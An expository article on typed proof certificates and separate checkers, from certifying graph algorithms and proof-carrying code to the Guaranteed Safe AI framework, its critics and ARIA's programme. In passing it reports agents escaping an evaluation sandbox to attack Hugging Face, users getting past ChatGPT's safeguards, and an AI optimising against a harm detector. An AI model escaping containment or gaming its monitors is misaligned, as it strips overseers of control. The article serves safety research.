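# Certifying the safety of AI systems with typed proof certificates and a separate checker

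## What a typed proof certificate is

A proof certificate is a data object that establishes a stated claim if it passes a fixed mechanical check. A prover, which can be a solver, a person or an AI model, produces the certificate, and a checker, usually a much smaller program, accepts or rejects it. Nobody has to trust the prover, because a bad certificate fails the check. A certificate is typed when its type determines exactly what it proves. Computer scientists have built such systems since the 1990s, first for graph algorithms and for machine code from untrusted sources. Some researchers now want to extend them to AI. A powerful system that nobody can fully inspect would supply its design or proposed action together with a proof that a stated safety property holds.

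The method is useful because finding a proof can be far harder than checking one. A program can always determine whether a given text proves a given mathematical sentence, within a number of steps known in advance, but no program can determine for every sentence whether a proof exists. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, start from this old result (the symbols stand for statements of the form "every case passes" and "some case passes", respectively) and show that a better prover does not remove the limit. Even a model trained on every proof ever written, with any computable budget of attempts, will give up on infinitely many sentences that have proofs. A better prover can prove more sentences within a given budget, but a proof that the checker accepts is equally good whatever produced it.

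### Certifying algorithms

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join pairs of vertices. It is bipartite if someone can colour its vertices red and green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. An ordinary program that tests whether a graph is bipartite prints only yes or no, so its user cannot tell a right answer from a bug. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that also returns a red-green colouring with a yes, or an odd cycle, which is a closed route along an odd number of edges, with a no.

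A two-colouring and an odd cycle are both easy to check. For a colouring, the checker goes through the edges once and confirms that the two ends of each edge have different colours. For a cycle, it confirms that every edge belongs to the graph, that the route returns to its starting vertex, and that the number of edges is odd. Such a cycle proves that no two-colouring exists, because colours must alternate along the route, and after an odd number of steps the starting vertex would need both colours.

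The standard method colours one vertex red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on. The program only needs to record, in addition, which neighbour gave each vertex its colour. It then inspects all the edges. If none joins two vertices of the same colour, the colouring is the certificate. If some edge joins two vertices u and v of the same colour, the program follows its records back from each of them to the first vertex. The two paths have lengths that are both even or both odd, so their total length is even, and adding the edge between u and v gives a closed walk of odd length.

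The user only has to see that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. They don't need to know any of the above, or that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle, which guarantees that the program has something to return.

McConnell and colleagues put the general pattern as follows. For an input $x$, the program returns an output $y$ and a witness $w$, their other word for a certificate. The checker evaluates a condition $W(x,y,w)$, and the user relies on a single implication:

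$$W(x,y,w) \Rightarrow \psi(x,y),$$

where $\psi(x,y)$ means that $y$ is a correct output for $x$. The condition has to be trivial to evaluate, and the implication has to have a simple proof. It is easy to get one without the other. Let $w$ be a complete log of the program's run: anyone can check the log, but the step from "the program did this" to "the answer is right" amounts to a correctness proof for the whole program. Or let $W$ simply be $\psi$. Now the implication is trivial, and the checker has to solve the original problem.

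The practice grew out of a bug in LEDA, a software library of graph algorithms that Mehlhorn and Näher maintained. In 1991 the library gained a planarity test, which checks whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the test had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was correct and well known, but the implementation was wrong, and they needed some days to find the mistake. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form that its user can easily check.

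Their checkers are short. LEDA's planarity module has 900 lines of code and its checkers 130. Another module, with 280 lines, finds a largest matching, meaning a largest set of edges no two of which share a vertex; its checker has 26. The certificate here is a labelling of the vertices with whole numbers, such that every edge either touches a vertex labelled 1 or joins two vertices with the same label of 2 or more. If $n_i$ vertices carry the label $i$, no matching can have more than

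$$n_1 + \lfloor n_2/2 \rfloor + \lfloor n_3/2 \rfloor + \dots$$

edges, because each vertex labelled 1 can serve only one edge of the matching, and $n_i$ vertices form at most $n_i/2$ pairs. A matching that reaches the bound is therefore as large as possible. It is hard to prove that a suitable labelling always exists, and hard to find one. Checking one is a matter of counting.

### Proof-carrying code

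Each of these certificates covers one output for one input. A safety claim usually covers a program's behavior on every possible input, and checking them one by one would never end. The usual solution is an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Kang and Kim point out that each of these three facts concerns one state or one step, so a finite proof can establish them from the program's text, and together they cover every run.

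George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, built certificates of this wider kind for machine code. An application often runs faster if part of it runs inside the core of the operating system, called the kernel, but code there can damage everything else on the machine. (This kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the code's author send a safety proof with it. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* added the theorems behind the method.

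First, the consumer, the party that will run the code, publishes a safety policy. The policy attaches a condition to each operation, so the program may load only from readable addresses and store only to writable ones. It also specifies what will hold when the code starts and what must hold when it finishes. In Necula and Lee's worked example, the operating system keeps a table with two words for each process, a tag and a data word. The code starts with the address of its own tag in a register, $r_0$. The policy guarantees that the code may read the tag at $r_0$ and the data word at $r_0+8$, and may write to the data word if the tag is not zero.

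The producer, whom nobody trusts, writes a program of seven instructions that adds one to the data word when the tag allows it. A fixed procedure then derives a formula from the machine code, the verification condition, whose truth suffices for safety. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction. For each load it adds the demand that the address be readable, for each store that it be writable, and at a branch it splits the formula into two cases. Slightly simplified, the result is

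$$\forall r_0, m:\ \mathit{Pre} \Rightarrow \mathrm{rd}(r_0+8)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{rd}(r_0+8-8)\ \wedge\ \bigl(m[r_0+8-8]\neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_0+8)\bigr).$$

Here $m$ is the content of memory, $\mathit{Pre}$ is the guarantee in the policy, and rd and wr mean "readable" and "writable". The clumsy $r_0+8-8$ appears because the program computes the tag's address from the address of the data word.

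Next the producer has to prove the formula. The first requirement is already part of the guarantee, and the other two follow once the proof has established that $r_0+8-8=r_0$. This equation needs a proof because arithmetic on a 64-bit processor wraps around, and the equation holds only if $r_0$ initially contained a legitimate register value, which the policy also guarantees.

The consumer extracts the code from the package, derives the formula again independently, and checks that the enclosed proof proves it. The proof is a term in a small typed language, the Edinburgh Logical Framework, in which every formula $P$ has a type $\mathrm{pf}\,P$ whose members are the proofs of $P$. Validating the proof is therefore type checking. Necula and Lee's type checker took about five pages of C code and checked this example in 1.4 milliseconds. Altering the code in transit will probably change the formula,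 so the old proof will no longer prove it. If the proof is still valid, the altered code is also safe. Necula's soundness theorem establishes that if code has a provable verification condition and is started as the policy promises, it reads only from permitted memory and, if it finishes, does so in a permitted state.

Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small routines that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. They wrote four by hand in assembly language and timed the checker on a 175-megahertz processor.

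| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Necula and Lee's prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times as long as it took to check one. After the check, the filters ran without further supervision and about ten times as fast as those of the Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and tests every memory access as it happens. The TCP filter had saved as much time as the check had taken after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the university's network.

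These programs were easy because they contain no loops. Necula and Lee had to write the loop's invariant by hand for a checksum routine of 39 instructions, and they regarded invariants as the main obstacle to automatic proofs. AI has changed this part most. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the correctness proof for one step of a compiler in the proof assistant Rocq. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the results, but they wrote none of the Rocq proofs directly. The checker's verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof.

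### Two senses of "typed"

The proof types in Necula's system are one case of a general correspondence between logic and programming. Philip Wadler's *Propositions as Types* traces its history. Haskell Curry noticed in 1934 that one can read a function's type as a proposition, and William Howard worked out the full correspondence in 1969. In the Curry-Howard correspondence, as it is now called, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

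Take the claim that if B and A both hold, then A and B both hold. As a type, it is $(B \wedge A) \to (A \wedge B)$. A certificate for it is the function that swaps the two halves of a pair:

$$\lambda z.\,(\mathrm{second}\ z,\ \mathrm{first}\ z)\ :\ (B \wedge A) \to (A \wedge B)$$

The symbol $\lambda z$ introduces a function with argument $z$. The type contains an arrow, so the type checker requires a function and gives $z$ the type $B \wedge A$. The body must then have the type $A \wedge B$, so it must be a pair containing a proof of A followed by a proof of B. The pair consists of the second half of $z$, which is a proof of A, and the first half, which is a proof of B, so the checker accepts the proof. If the prover had sent $\lambda z.\,(\mathrm{first}\ z,\ \mathrm{second}\ z)$ instead, the checker would have rejected it, because a proof of B appears where the type requires a proof of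 A.

Realistic claims need "for every" and "there exists". Howard also proposed types for these, now called dependent types, and proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq build on them. With dependent types, "for every input and every number of steps, this program does not violate the policy" is a type, though finding a member of it may be very hard.

Programmers also use "type" more loosely, to mean the kind of thing a data object is. In this second sense, a typed certificate has a label giving its kind, and each kind has its own fixed check. For example, the bipartite program labels its certificate "two-colouring" or "odd cycle", and the checker runs the test for that label. The certificate contains no formal proof, because whoever designed the test did the reasoning once. Such checks are usually fast and simple, but every new kind requires new code to trust and a new argument that passing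 the test implies the claim. In the first sense of "typed", a single type checker handles all certificates. Necula used the same one for packet filters and for extensions to the programming language ML, and changed only the list of rules he gave it.

A system can combine the two. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, defines 22 types of certificate for the computations that surround a language model. One type covers how far the retrieved documents support or contradict an answer, and another covers the conditions before and after an agent's action. The design comes from an earlier system for analysing patents, described in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), in which a certificate is a record with fields for data, such as the evidence and a score, and fields for proofs about those data. Koomullil counts a certificate as valid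 only if Lean accepts it at its declared type and an audit finds no undeclared axioms. The audit is necessary because Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that can stand in for a missing proof of any statement, and without the audit a prover could fill every proof field with it.

### Soundness, kernels and the trusted base

A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, soundness depends on a small core program called the kernel, which checks each finished proof from the beginning. Most of the other software helps to find proofs, and mistakes in it don't affect soundness. Lean's kernel has about 5,000 lines of C++, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis*.

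Peano Lab, a teaching program for proofs in arithmetic, has an even smaller checker, at 234 lines. Its documentation, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, states the principle in a heading, "Certificates are data, not authority". A prover can build an object labelled "proof of an implication" at any time, but the object proves nothing until the checker has matched it, piece by piece, against the formula in question. The De Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, is that a small program which anyone can inspect should suffice to check a formal proof. In an older design, LCF, only a few trusted functions can create a theorem, and the rest of the software has to go through them. LCF protects the logic just as well, but a written-out proof is more practical because its owner can store it, send it to a stranger and have a different checker examine it.

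The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its claim, and it extends well beyond the kernel. Kang and Kim name four conditions that an accepted safety proof depends on but does not establish. The checker must accept only genuine proofs in its theory, which widely used kernels have sometimes failed to do. The theory must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical description must fit the deployed system.

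If a theory is consistent, every safety claim it proves of the form "no run ever violates the policy" is true, although it can still prove false statements of other kinds. Suppose the theory proved such a claim and the claim were false. Then some particular run would violate the policy, and the theory could prove that by stepping through the run. It would therefore prove both a statement and its negation, which would make it inconsistent. Consistency itself remains an assumption, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may prove it, but the same question then arises about the stronger theory.

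In practice, the weak spots are often mundane, such as the choice of axioms. Necula admitted that he chose the axioms for machine arithmetic "a bit haphazardly" and added more as he needed them. Every axiom is part of the trusted base, and a single false one could let through a proof of an unsafe program. Koomullil's audit at least names such assumptions, which doesn't make them true but lets users see and reject them. Of the 46 declarations audited, 17 depend on no axioms. The other 29 use at most Lean's three standard axioms and a list of named assumptions, some of them questionable, such as that a language model has correctly judged whether two sentences mean the same.

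### Tests, signatures, explanations and approvals

Other documents are also called certificates or serve a similar purpose. A test report, for example, records that a system behaved well in the cases somebody tried. Even if every entry is beyond doubt, the report doesn't show how the system will behave on an input nobody tested. Kang and Kim illustrate this with a July 2026 incident in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated evaluation environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

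A digital signature shows who released a program and that nobody has altered it since. Necula and Lee considered signatures as an alternative to proofs and expected them to be quicker to check, but they objected that a trusted party can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) uses cryptography differently, in a proposed descendant of proof-carrying code. An AI agent supplies an action together with short cryptographic evidence that the action meets a published policy, and the verifier does not have to rerun the agent or see all its private data. Because this evidence is about the action itself, it is a certificate in the sense used here, though it adds the assumptions of the cryptography to the trusted base.

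A language model can also explain in words why its action is safe. The explanation may well be right, but there is no fixed procedure for accepting or rejecting it, and fluent prose can keep a reader from noticing a gap in the argument. Koomullil adds that a chain of reasoning that ends in a confident conclusion may rest on a step the model never used.

A regulator's approval is a decision by people with legal authority. They can weigh questions that a mechanical check can't settle, such as whether a benefit justifies a risk or whether a safety property is the right one to require. They may take proof certificates into account, but the approval's force comes from their legal authority, and another regulator may decide differently given the same file. Running the same check on a proof certificate gives the same result no matter who runs it.

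### A valid certificate for the wrong claim

A certificate proves only the claim it states. Peano Lab keeps a separate copy of the formula that the user first entered, so that a valid proof of an easier formula cannot be accepted as a proof of the original. This does not help if the original formula was wrong. The policy for Necula and Lee's packet filters set no requirement for a filter's final result, so a filter that discarded every packet could have carried a valid proof. Likewise, a proof that a sorting program's output is in order does not show that the output contains the same elements as the input, since an empty list also counts as ordered.

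McConnell and colleagues give a case in which the mistake is much harder to see. A program computes, for each vertex $v$ of a network of one-way edges, the cost $D(v)$ of the cheapest route from a starting point $s$. The checker tests three conditions:

- $D(s)=0$;
- $D(v) \le D(u)+c(u,v)$ for every edge from $u$ to $v$ with cost $c(u,v)$, so that no edge offers a shortcut;
- every vertex $v$ other than $s$ has an incoming edge that accounts for its value exactly, with $D(v)=D(u)+c(u,v)$.

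If all edges have positive length, only the true distances satisfy all three conditions. With zero-length edges, false distances can satisfy them too. Suppose the edge from $s$ to $u$ has length 1, and the edges from $u$ to $v$ and from $v$ back to $u$ have length 0. The true distance to both $u$ and $v$ is 1, but the program reports 0 everywhere. The starting value is right, no edge offers a shortcut, and the values at $u$ and $v$ account for each other. The checker correctly finds that all three conditions hold, so it accepts the false distances. To repair the check, McConnell and colleagues require a whole number $k$ at every vertex, which must increase along any zero-length edge that accounts for a value. The false distances above would require both $k(u)<k(v)$ and $k(v)<k(u)$, which is impossible.

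## The specification and the world model behind a safety proof

A correct proof about a program doesn't necessarily show that the program is safe. For example, an insulin pump's controller reads a patient's blood sugar and sets a dose. A prover might establish that the dose never exceeds ten units, whatever the reading. But whether ten units is too much depends on the patient's weight, what they have eaten and how their body responds, and none of that is in the program. To prove that the pump won't harm the patient, someone must first write down how doses change blood sugar and which levels count as harmful.

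In symbols, let $f$ be the controller and $x$ a reading. A claim about inputs and outputs has the form

$$\forall x:\ R(x, f(x)),$$

where $R$ might be "the dose is at most ten units". A claim about outcomes needs more. Let $s$ be the patient's true condition, $o(s)$ the reading it produces, and $W(s,a)$ the condition that follows when the pump gives the dose $a$. The claim is then

$$\forall s \in S_0:\ W\bigl(s, f(o(s))\bigr) \in \mathit{Safe}.$$

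Here $o$ and $W$ make up the world model, $\mathit{Safe}$ is the safety specification, and $S_0$ contains the conditions the claim covers. A checker can confirm that the formula follows from the definitions. It has no access to the patient, so it can't confirm that $W$ describes a real patient.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a thesis for a British research programme, makes the same distinction. Input-output specifications are enough for a property like adversarial robustness, which requires that slight changes to an input leave the output unchanged, but not for any physical kind of safety. Necula and Lee hardly faced this problem with their packet filters. Their policy defined safety as permitted use of memory, so the only world model they needed was a few axioms about the processor.

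### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, built a general framework around this point. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. By their definition, an AI system is Guaranteed Safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, under these conditions:

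- the specification encodes the risks that society will accept, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation;
- the verifier guarantees, in numbers, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model;
- the world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where it can.

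"Verifier" is a broader term here than "checker" and covers whatever search or computation produces the guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof that the specification holds for all inputs, or a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues allow an estimate of such a bound that converges to the correct value as computation increases. They place no conditions on how the AI was made, so a network that nobody understands qualifies if the verifier can establish that its outputs satisfy the specification.

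They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
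| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Tests filled in at random from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Written by AI in parts, all of them audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
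| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Eventual full coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
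| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

On the world-model scale, level 0 has no model because nobody has written the assumptions down, and level 5 needs no model because the safety claim holds however the world behaves. One system can use different levels for different parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for a system's sensors but not for its interactions with society.

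Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For messier environments, Dalrymple and colleagues propose having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program that people can read, or inferring a probability distribution over theories from data, an approach Bengio has pursued. They hope that building a world model will be easier than understanding the AI itself, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

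People are the hardest thing to model, because a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable would amount to a general intelligence. The framework therefore uses a nondeterministic world model, which lists a set of things a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The proof has to hold for every action in the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 when a guarantee has to be strong. Tests at levels 1 to 5 can reveal a failure, but passing them doesn't show how many failures remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also become unreliable when conditions change. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably has a low failure rate, but that rate may rise once other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive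 more aggressively around them.

At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would eventually reach every input, but anyone who stops it after a week can't tell how much it has missed. Level 8 adds a measure of how much was missed. Level 9, which includes formal proof certificates, guarantees that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no higher than the stated one. Level 10 adds a proof that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues note that formal proofs don't need this because people only have to understand the checker.

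### When the world model is wrong

A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* deals with error in the model. Suppose that someone has proved, relative to the world model, that a system stays safe for $n$ steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. As long as the model is right, the proof applies. The chance that it is right at the first step is at least $1-\epsilon$, at the first two steps at least $(1-\epsilon)^2$, and so on, which gives

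$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}) \ge (1-\epsilon)^n.$$

A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has $\epsilon = 0.001$. Over 10 steps the guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 99%, over 100 steps 90%, and over 1,000 steps about 37%. To have 99% over 1,000 steps, one needs

$$\epsilon \le 1 - 0.99^{1/1000} \approx 0.00001,$$

a model a hundred times as accurate.

The 37% is a lower limit, and the system may well do better, since many errors in a model are harmless. But the multiplication assumes that, as long as no error has happened, the chance of one at the next step stays below $\epsilon$. Someone who knows only the overall error rate for each step can guarantee only $1-n\epsilon$, which is zero in this example. The value of $\epsilon$ usually comes from observation, so it is outside the proof. A rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often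 the model will fail when an opponent is looking for situations in which it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that compares what happens while the system runs with what the world model allows. When the two diverge, a simpler backup system takes over. Switching the system off is often not enough, because a moving car, for example, still needs a driver. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. Shorter periods alone don't improve the overall guarantee, since a hundred guarantees of ten steps each multiply to the same 37%. They help if the operator uses each pause to correct the world model.

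### A DNA synthesiser and a chatbot

Among the easy early targets that Dalrymple and colleagues list is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Let $L$ be a finite list of forbidden sequences and $f$ the program that decides on each order $x$. The specification fits on one line:

$$\forall x:\ (\exists\, \ell \in L:\ \ell \text{ occurs in } x) \Rightarrow f(x) = \text{refuse}.$$

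This is a claim about inputs and outputs, so ordinary program verification can handle it. The program goes through the order position by position, and the invariant is that no forbidden sequence starts at any position it has passed. The world model can be very small, because it only has to state that the machine makes nothing the program hasn't released. The formula doesn't define danger, because the experts who drew up the list have already decided which sequences are dangerous. If they left out a harmful sequence, the machine will make it, and the certificate will still be valid.

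The same paper describes a far more ambitious version, in which an AI "bioengineering agent" verifies that any given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a cautious bound. That specification requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, even the specification is out of reach. "You can stop taking the tablets now" is good advice for one reader and fatal for another, so the proof would need a model of the readers and of what they do next. It would also need a definition of harm. Dalrymple's thesis defines it by comparison with what would have happened otherwise:

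$$P(\text{injured with the AI acting, but not if it had done nothing}) \le p.$$

That condition is precise once somebody has a definition of "injured" and a model that gives the probabilities. Both are conceivable for a pump controller, but people will disagree about which cases of bad advice about a marriage or a career count as injuries.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider two ways to make the task easier. One could require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Or one could replace harm with a measurable proxy that usually tracks it, such as the score from a trained harm detector. A proof that every answer scores low would then be only about the detector's scores and would not show that the answers are harmless. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a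 target, so a capable system that optimises against the detector will tend to find harmful answers that score low.

Sometimes a specification for the whole system is easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels, but a collision between a car and a person is fairly easy to define in a model of the road. Specifying the whole system isn't easier for a chatbot, because its effects depend on how its users' minds respond to it.

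### Provably compliant systems

A year before the framework, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made the stronger proposal of rebuilding the infrastructure around AI so that it acts only on proof. They define a provably compliant system as any hardware, software or social system that provably meets formal specifications. Its software is proof-carrying code of the kind Necula introduced. Its hardware enforces "provable contracts" by checking that each action complies with a formal rule before carrying it out. A graphics processor of this kind would run only programs that carry the required proof. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by fixing a voting procedure.

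Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the idea with a terrorist group that uses AI to plan the release of a virus. The design program would not output a design without proof that it was safe for humans, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not fly. If an attacker opened a device, its sensors would detect this and the device would erase its cryptographic keys.

They also expect that the most powerful AI systems in use will mostly not be neural networks. Networks are good at learning, but once a network has learned an algorithm, other software could extract it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case in which an automated tool turned a network that had learned to add numbers into a Python program. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly.

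Tegmark and Omohundro subtitle their paper "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from them. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful and hostile AI may find it.

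This argument has two gaps. First, if the axioms leave out a relevant fact about the machine, a safe machine can lack a proof of its safety. Second, even if the description is complete and a proof exists, the proof may be too long to write down. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, so a proof that went through them one by one would be valid but impossible to write out. The argument better supports a more modest rule, which Omohundro later stated himself, that systems should be designed from the start so that their safety has a proof short enough to find.

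### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson concludes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. He argues from the premise that proofs are about symbols. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

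In the comments under the post, Omohundro answered with the example of bridges. Engineers have precise rules for building them, and millions of bridges stand for decades. If an AI designs a bridge, it can supply a proof that the design follows the rules, so nobody has to trust the AI. Another commenter objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and took this as a reason to extend proofs to everything an adversary might do.

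Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every strategy for safe AI makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is true, and it is an advantage over tests whose assumptions are unstated. But it doesn't fully answer Dickson's point that a result that depends on uncertain assumptions is an estimate and shouldn't be called a guarantee.

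Dickson's next premise is that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the same objection to the DNA proposal, calling it "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

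Omohundro replied that he had something much simpler in mind. A synthesiser would accept only sequences digitally signed by a body that has declared them safe, and the proof would show that nobody can bypass this requirement. This is feasible, and it leaves the signing body to judge the biology, but it is a narrower claim than the published ones. Tegmark and Omohundro had written of designs "provably safe for humans", and the bioengineering agent in the Guaranteed Safe AI paper would have to judge sequences that no one has classified.

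Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could take control, good world models must be possible, because the AI would have to predict the world well to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan, not just the one the AI would use. The AI's model may also be inside a neural network, where nobody can audit it.

Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Dickson cites a project in which Google scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and ended up with 1.4 petabytes of data. A reply in the same discussion points out that a proof need not simulate anything. For a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the energy

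$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

never changes, so the weight's distance from its resting point, $x$, can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. One needs an upper limit on the starting energy, not the exact position and speed $v$, and the bound holds forever. Proofs about controllers often work this way. Whether anything comparable exists for a brain, or for a large neural network, is doubtful, as another commenter said at once.

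A software engineer in that discussion questioned how anyone could write the specification. One can state what a program should do and prove that it does it, but it is unclear how to state that it never sets off an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would have to cover all the ways the rest of the world might break. Omohundro proposes proving instead that each piece of infrastructure withstands attack. This protects whatever infrastructure people have rebuilt, but an AI could still act outside it, and Omohundro conceded that an AI in hiding is potentially a huge problem.

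Human psychology makes this difficulty worse. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the framework, a critic asks how anyone would construct a model that soundly covers all human reactions to an AI's words. Formally, a nondeterministic model can do this by listing every possible reaction. But some people will do something disastrous in response to almost any sentence. If the list includes those reactions, no useful chatbot can pass, and if it omits them, the model is wrong. Another critic of the same post calls the idea of such useful and sound models "risible", and adds that monitoring at run time would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection to monitoring seems unfair, because the guarantee is relative to a model and monitoring checks whether that model still fits.

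Dickson also says the advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe objected that Guaranteed Safe AI requires a bound on the probability of failure, which may well be above zero. Dickson replied that against an adversary only a bound very close to zero is worth having. He argued that a synthesiser that makes a weapon 1% of the time is not safe enough, and that even a weak guarantee would take nearly as much modelling as a strong one. He is right about the synthesiser, but a proven 1% limit on some costly failure could be valuable for a power grid or a supply chain, where there may be no adversary searching for the worst case.

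Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can handle. The framework partly avoids this problem, because the verifier can check each proposed output without examining the network that produced it. The talk's second objection is harder to avoid. Hatfield-Dodds argues that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem", because one now has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort analysing the threats directly.

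Dickson also doubts that AI can help in time. He expected it to get better at proving but saw little sign that it would help with models and specifications before it became superhuman. Dalrymple and colleagues think it can propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. AI has since improved at proving faster than even the advocates expected, but people still have to review specifications.

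Finally, Dickson asks how the owner of a machine could know that it is the one described in the proof. The circuit may have a defect or a hidden back door, and the user of an internet chatbot can't inspect anything. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper-detecting hardware and provably valid sensor readings among the problems still to solve. Omohundro illustrates the difficulty with Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that treats memory as reliable then no longer applies.

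### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, put the idea into practice with a programme that Dalrymple directed. It announced a budget of £59 million in *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards we need for transformational AI*. At the centre of the 2024 thesis was a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would do most of the work in three roles:

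- together with human experts, they would write a mathematical model of the task's surroundings, and the safety specification;
- they would search for proofs that the probability of harm stays below a bound, and write certificates for a checker that is itself formally verified;
- they would train the network that does the actual job, in a way that makes it easier to verify.

If verification failed, a backup controller would take over, which would perform worse but have stronger guarantees. Dalrymple wanted the certificate language to accept many kinds of argument, including those based on barrier certificates and supermartingales, which are functions used to prove limits on which states a system can reach or how likely it is to reach them. The programme aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9.

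Dalrymple thought this could work first in applications that met three criteria: the science should be settled in principle, the system should not be chaotic, and some existing method should provide a baseline. The leading candidates were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks, while few of the things people ask chatbots about would qualify.

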